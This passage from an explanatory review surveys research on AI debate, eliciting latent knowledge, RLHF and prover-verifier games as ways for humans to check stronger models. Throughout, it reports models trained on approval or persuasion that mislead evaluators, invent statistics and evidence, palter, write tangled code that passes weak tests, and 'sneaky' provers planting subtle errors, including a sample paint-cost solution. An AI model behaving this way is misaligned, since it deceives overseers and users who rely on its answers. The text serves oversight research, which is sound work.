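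| Consultant wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The consultant gained about as much agreement when it was wrong as when it was right. Like Explanation A in the example of one hundred answers, it persuaded judges without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

Making the consultant wrong half the time also favors debate in the comparison, since many real systems are right more often. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, their accuracy would match the 70.1 percent they achieved with debate once the consultant was right about 70 percent of the time. But they might trust such a consultant more and accept more of its mistakes.

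Debate mainly helped judges with mainstream views, who were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies.

Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50 percent. Each judge took part in several sessions, however, so the 896 sessions provide less evidence than sessions with 896 different judges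 would have.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people, each of whom took part in only one session. The experiments covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In each experiment, about half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, so the judges were closer to real novice evaluators.

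Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so the margin of error on their final accuracy is about ten points either way, a range that includes 50 percent.

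In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after the debate, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Accuracy was 62.2 percent after the discussion, so discussing the debate did not improve it further. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for all judges. A reviewer could therefore decide the cases they are confident about and send the others to an expert.

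### Jargon and other ways to win a debate

An opponent can point out what an explanation omits, but the judge may still prefer whichever side sounds better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories that had known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both described the case, made their accusations, and then replied to each other. They could interpret the evidence differently but not invent any.

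The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story. They then rewrote the arguments of one side, either the one accusing the culprit or the one accusing the innocent suspect, in one of four ways that might exploit a bias in human judgment. They made two versions for each combination of story, side and method, which gave 64 manipulated debates and 68 in total. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for choosing correctly.

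| Way of arguing | What changed | Shift toward the manipulated side, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Information placed so that it framed what followed | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding words that added no information | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
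| Verbosity | A longer case, with one more supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

A shift of 8.6 points means that if judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59 percent would choose the manipulated side. This combined effect is statistically significant, but none of the four manipulations has a significant effect alone. The interval for jargon runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 18, so the experiment can't show whether jargon helps a debater. It also doesn't show whether any of the four manipulations works better than the others.

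The manipulations helped whichever side used them. They would therefore tend to make verdicts more accurate when the side accusing the culprit used them, and less accurate when the side accusing the innocent suspect did. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

Typical jargon might have less effect than the jargon in these debates. Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. Because the results cover only manipulations that had already swayed an AI judge, they are a poor guide to how people respond to ordinary jargon. They may be a fair guide to the effect of a model trained to win debates, since training also selects for whatever sways the judge.

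Opponents also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and the opponent's reply still addressed the original argument. In a real debate, the opponent could explain the jargon or point out the fallacy. The experiment shows that judges don't reliably see through such tactics by themselves, but it doesn't test debate's main defence against them, which is the opponent's rebuttal.

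After giving their verdicts, only 30 percent of people could identify the side that had argued in a biased way. These people had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have helped them resist it, but people may also have been more likely to call an argument biased once they had rejected it.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent of the time when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which that debater spoke second may just have been harder. Overall, judges did little better than guessing.

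Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help more than simplifying the language, but those who did so unprompted may already have been better at solving detective stories.

### Judges who already know the AI system's answer

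The judges in these debates didn't know which answer the AI system would have given if asked directly. Someone checking a chatbot's advice has usually read it already, and may then favour evidence that supports it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this by telling people that an AI system was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions out of four.

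In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made an initial guess and then talked to a chatbot. Half of them read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. This group was right 73 percent of the time and the other group 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone would have scored 75 percent, so people would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

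Reading both arguments seemed to help when the chatbot was wrong, since people who had read them moved less toward its answer and were more accurate. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, opposing arguments could be valuable even if they barely raise average accuracy, because reviewers are needed for the cases the system gets wrong.

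The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to look into, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for the others. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

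After doing their own research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of its claims. The brother could easily do the same if he looked up the advice about fat. He would find that the physiology is right, and each true detail would make the bad advice seem more reliable.

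Ten more people answered the same questions using only web searches. They were right 73 percent of the time, about as often as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The best two scored 87.5 and 89.6 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that reading the AI's answer lowered the other participants' scores, but reviewers may do better if they research a question before seeing the AI's answer.

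### True answers with no short explanation

Debate has a deeper problem when the honest side's reasons are hard to put simply. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described OpenAI's research in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew little physics. They observed that experts are often justified in being 90 percent sure of an answer even when they can't write down an argument that a lay person could check step by step. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience they can't easily pass on.

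Suppose an inventor claims that a wheel with hinged weights will turn forever because the weights on one side always hang further out and so pull harder. Almost anyone can follow this argument. A physicist can reject it in one sentence by citing conservation of energy, but a judge who has never studied physics must take that on trust. To refute the claim in steps the judge could check, the physicist would have to show how many weights hang on each side, how far out they are, and why their pulls cancel.

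A rule that debaters may use only plain language would bar the physicist's one line but not affect the inventor's argument. Length limits would make this worse. An honest debater who had to replace a technical concept with several steps in everyday language might not have room for all of them, and the opponent could then attack the gaps. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per turn, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100.

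Removing the limit creates the opposite difficulty, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. For example, the debater can pick a claim that would be true if their answer were right, but otherwise has only an even chance of being true. The debater asserts this claim, says the answer follows from it, and defends both assertions in the same way.

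Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks any statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then split each assertion into two more, and so on. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions. Only one is false, and the debater doesn't know which. A judge who checked ten at random would miss the false one 92 percent of the time.

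The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but not where the mistake is. The opponent can then say only that some step must be false, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. The judge can't easily tell the two situations apart. Small doubts about each step add up, even when the argument is sound. A judge who was 99 percent sure of each of 128 independent steps would be only 28 percent sure that all of them were true.

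Plain wording doesn't expose this kind of mistake, because every step can be easy to understand and almost every step is true. It would help more in the brother's case, where the fact about enzyme capsules takes one plain sentence and is easy to look up. A plain-language rule would therefore handicap the honest side less when its best argument is short without technical terms. None of the experiments with human judges described here tested such a rule.

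### Proposed solutions

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's article suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument in language the judge can understand before the debate starts. Each could then quote the other's text and demand support for any weak passage. Barnes replied that this would work, and was close to how she expected people to run debates in practice, but only when the whole argument was short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of a computation that humans can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system could judge is short.

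Another reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the long argument was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted it would always work. An expert may distrust an argument only because similar ones have gone wrong before, and may have no way to prove that to the judge.

Debaters might also keep their technical terms and explain them only when challenged. To stop debaters from changing their meaning halfway through, Barnes and Christiano had already introduced a form of cross-examination in which a debater can ask a saved copy of the opponent what an earlier statement meant. This could also let the physicist cite the conservation of energy in one line and define it if the judge or the inventor asked, though the judge would still have to decide whether to believe what the physicist said.

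The main theoretical response is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In its procedure, one debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. An honest second debater can then spread its doubt across the claims without knowing which is wrong. The paper proves that under certain conditions, the honest side can win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion, which excludes many long arguments in which every step has to hold. The proof also concerns idealised debaters and judges, so it can't show how people would cope with the probabilities.

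A judge could instead check steps at random. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, a random check has at least a one in 20 chance of finding the problem, whatever the AI system says in its defence. This works well when an argument is short or contains many mistakes. But if only one step in 128 is false, a judge would have to check 122 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Each extra check also gives a person another chance to reject a true step by mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges found some of the invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

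Michael and colleagues hope that judges who can't follow either side will at least say they are unsure, so that someone can consult an expert. That would protect the brother's patient, but it requires judges to recognise when they can't follow the arguments. In the debates about science-fiction stories, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time.

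## Training models to convince people and training them to be checkable

In most of the debate experiments, a judge's verdict had no effect on later arguments, because the debaters were people or models that had finished training. But in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters' verdicts change the model. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts, and then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, so the truth of an answer matters only as far as the raters can recognise it.

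Suppose the patient's brother is one of the raters. He approves the plain advice to avoid fat and rejects an answer that recommends enzyme capsules and a normal diet, which sounds reckless to him. If enough raters do the same, training will make the advice about fat more common.

### True reports and believable ones

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a planned action. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened. The model may have information that something is wrong, but people see only the picture. Developers could therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about the scene, such as whether a diamond in a vault is still there.

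People supply the training answers, using scenes simple enough for them to understand. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those scenes. A "direct translator" puts the model's own information into ordinary language, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, such as when the diamond is gone but the video still shows it. People can't label such scenes correctly, and if a few get into the training data with the wrong label, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

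A direct translator and a human simulator can both use plain words. If the model had information about enzyme capsules, the direct translator would mention them to the brother, while the human simulator would tell him what he expected to hear.

Even in theory, it is hard to distinguish a model that reports honestly on what another model knows from a "human simulator" that gives the answers a person would believe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the underlying model. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among situations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers vary more without making them more honest.

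### Evaluators before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects evaluators. The study used two small models, now several generations old. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, worked on the story questions. They had a copy of the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer-science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

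Wen and colleagues trained the story model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

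| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they weren't trying less hard.

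Before training, the story model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, it argued consistently. It also invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics".

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the program from the trained model passed 26.8 percent of the official tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the program from the model before training, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests. Training on approval therefore doesn't reliably push a model towards either plain or obscure wording. This is consistent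 with Cruz and Lombrozo's suggestion that models may learn to add jargon, but also with models learning to leave it out.

### What a replication found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and found serious problems. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the model saw only the first few hundred. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. They scored an argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could reward it only for sounding right. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

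Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward increased, so the original decline depended on details of the setup.

They tested only the general reward on stories and did not repeat the human evaluations. They note that the length limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability.

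A version of the critique posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original team. They say shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the specific reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long source.

The reply has some merit, because a reward model without the story resembles a rater who can't check an answer. But the model being trained usually lacked the information too, so it often had no way to find the right answer. An AI system that does know more than its raters might learn to give right answers if they are easier to defend, or wrong ones if raters find those more appealing. The original experiment can't show which. The evaluators' error rates are still good evidence that people who have the source and a few minutes to check it can miss well-defended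 mistakes.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

Other work has found similar side effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave top marks to more than 80 percent of a model's answers, an increase of 48 percent, while misleading language became more common. One form it measured was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. The advice about fat has much the same effect, intended or not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link preferences in the training data to a model's later tendency to agree uncritically with its users.

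In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made persuasion the main goal of training. An AI prosecutor received the evidence from a historical trial at London's Old Bailey and had three turns to convince an AI juror that the defendant was guilty. Its reward was the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, another AI model could identify claims that the prosecutor had made up.

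When a juror's initial estimate was 10 percent, the smaller of the two main models raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutritional advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's estimate, but so were misrepresentation and invented evidence. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could strengthen whichever were easiest to find.

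Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Describing acceptable and unacceptable tactics, or first training the models on honest examples, reduced the bad tactics at the start. Much of the benefit disappeared as training for persuasion continued.
- Teaching the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at it. They used about as many bad tactics as before.
- Subtracting from the reward for each kind of bad tactic cut the number per trial by more than half, but the models became less persuasive than they did without the penalty. The best results came from combining the penalty with descriptions of the tactics and honest examples from a stronger model.

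The penalty worked better against coercion, such as pressing the juror to change its estimate, than against false or distorted claims. These results all come from AI jurors and an AI auditor, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. For the second remedy, the result is still a reason for caution about relying on a model's ability to recognise false claims, because that ability did little to stop the model from making them when it was rewarded only for persuasion.

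### Completeness and soundness

A different approach is to reward answers that a weaker checker can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define this property, checkability, for a "prover" that writes solutions and a "verifier" that accepts or rejects them. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 if it rejects it. There are two conditions:

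- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution h(x) is correct, and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover s of the same type as the helpful one, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

A verifier could achieve completeness alone by accepting everything, or soundness alone by rejecting everything. Soundness is much stricter than a low error rate on ordinary wrong answers, because it must hold even when the prover searches for the wrong answer most likely to be accepted. A reviewer who catches 49 of 50 typical mistakes may still fail if the next 50 all resemble the one they missed.

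No real verifier meets these conditions perfectly, and a human one also gets tired and misreads things. Zhang and colleagues work out what a person can still guarantee through a series of small checks. Suppose a false claim has at most a 53 percent chance of passing each check, including the chance that the reviewer slips up. Seven checks then let it through at most about 1.2 percent of the time. But if the reviewer wrongly fails a true claim on 3 percent of checks, seven checks will reject about 19 percent of true claims. Adding checks therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness.

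### Training a prover against a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues, working at OpenAI, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. A program could tell whether a solution was right by comparing its final answer with the known one. In the main experiment the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training as the prover. Each round went as follows:

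1. The researchers trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learned to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier. At random, its instructions told it either to be helpful or to be "sneaky", which meant writing a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models.

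This method differs from training on approval in the reward it uses in the second step. For each problem and role, the prover writes several solutions, and the researchers subtract the average verifier score from each one's score. Any solution that scores below average gets −1. A solution that scores above average earns its score if it fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky one) and loses that amount if it doesn't. The table compares the rewards for four invented solutions with what they would earn if only approval counted.

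| Solution | Verifier score, relative to average | Approval only | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | +4 | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| Right and fairly convincing | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −5 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

The convincing mistake scores highest of the four if only approval counts, but lowest in the helpful role, where being more convincing would lower its score further. The sneaky role is used to find such mistakes so that the verifier can learn from them in the next round.

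Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier, and their mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates split the cost of painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution is plain and correct except for one division. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100, when they need only three gallons and owe $75 each.

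In early rounds of training, even a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by superficial features. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier trained on such solutions learns to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. They think this is why another version of the reward, which gave the same low score to every solution that didn't fit the role, worked less well. The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

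### The human test and the legibility tax

The verifier stood in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested people. They gave 75 contractors a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The contractors made 15,983 judgments and never learned whether they were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

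Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. They had much more trouble with a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The main benefit of checkability training was therefore that it kept solutions clear, which training for correctness alone did not.

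The checkable prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the checkable prover solved about 60 percent of the problems in the experiment, while the other solved about 80 percent.

The human evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They became worse at judging these solutions in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the result is right, the training made the small verifier harder to fool but produced mistakes that were harder for people to catch. This is plausible because the verifier was retrained on each new kind of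 mistake and the contractors were not.

The wrong solutions in the main test came from provers trained to give correct ones. The test supports the claim that people can check a helpful model's work more easily. It provides little evidence about soundness for human readers, which requires them to reject wrong solutions designed to mislead them.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote the explanation. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver only to be correct, then leaving it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator also had two roles. In the "faithful" role it had to keep the solver's answer, and in the "sneaky" role it had to argue for a wrong one.

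| Model | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained by a version of the older method | 22.3% |

The translator kept almost all of the solver's accuracy, but the design nearly guaranteed this. A translation counts as "faithful" as long as its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 percent of the time. The 22.3 percent figure also makes the older method look worse than it did in the original experiment. Kim and Lee used the much weaker Llama 2 and changed several details. They acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

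They did not test the explanations on people, and one of their examples shows why that matters. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, then adds 42 to get the correct answer, 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version gives yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then states "Answer: 168" without including the addition.

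The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps and ends with "Answer: 126 books". A reader who has forgotten that the answer should be the total might well prefer this version, because its answer follows from the last line of working. The faithful version is shorter and tidier than the solver's, and Kim and Lee describe it as getting straight to the point, but it is harder to check. Leaving the comparison group out of a plain summary of a medical trial causes the same kind of loss.

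A translator must also keep the solver's wrong answers, which here were 43 percent of the total. The reward was meant to discourage convincing translations of these answers but did so only weakly. Going by the published formula and settings, a convincing translation of a wrong answer could lose at most about 1.7 points, while an unconvincing one always lost 2. Readers would therefore depend on the verifier to flag wrong answers.

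### Using a critic to set the reward

These methods need problems with known answers. When the answer isn't known, a judge has to supply the reward, and a second model could help the judge by criticising the answer first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with AI judges that were weaker than the models they judged. One model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second model then wrote a reply agreeing or disagreeing, with reasons.

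The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Model and judge | Task | Improvement with a critic | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
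|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% and 53% |

(The first improvement fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.)

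For the three pairs that benefited, the judge accepted a smaller share of wrong answers with the critic, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about the same share of right answers. A training reward needs this pattern because each wrong answer accepted teaches the model to repeat a mistake. A single criticism produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

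The critic did not help when it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. In those pairs, the judges also checked solutions less often after seeing a critique, and tended to summarise the critique instead. People may do the same. If a critic told the brother that the advice about fat was wrong, he would gain most by looking up the enzymes, but he might just decide whether the advice or the criticism sounded more like it came from a doctor.

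Five pairs of models are too few to establish when critics help, and the experiment did not train any model on the judges' verdicts. The tasks had known answers so that the researchers could score the judges. Whether the benefit extends to questions without known answers is still unknown, though human judges have also done better with opposing arguments in some experiments.

### Why easy wording is not enough

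A developer who wants understandable answers could ask raters to reward simple wording. The incorrect solution to the paint problem would score very well because it uses short steps and everyday words, but so would a correct solution in the same style. The reward wouldn't favour the correct one. Checkability training penalises the helpful prover for the mistake, and penalises it more if the verifier rated the solution as convincing. The prover may learn to use plain wording if that helps the verifier, but the reward doesn't require it.

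The results so far come from grade-school mathematics, an unusually favourable subject. Each problem has a single known answer, so a program can label thousands of solutions without anyone reading them. The solutions are short and follow standard patterns. Everything needed to find a mistake is in the problem or in common knowledge, so a careful reader can supply a missing step.

The human test also weakened evaluators by limiting their time, not their knowledge. A contractor who missed the wrong division in 45 seconds could find it in five minutes with a calculator, but the brother could reread the advice about fat for a week and still not learn that enzyme capsules exist. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they used one fairly easy set of problems and that the method suits subjects where collecting correct answers is practical. They hope that training on many such subjects would carry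 over to others, but they did not test this.

In medicine, someone would have to decide which answers are correct. A person who had never heard of enzyme replacement would wrongly label the advice to avoid fat as correct. The training would then reward the helpful prover for making that advice convincing and teach the verifier to accept it.
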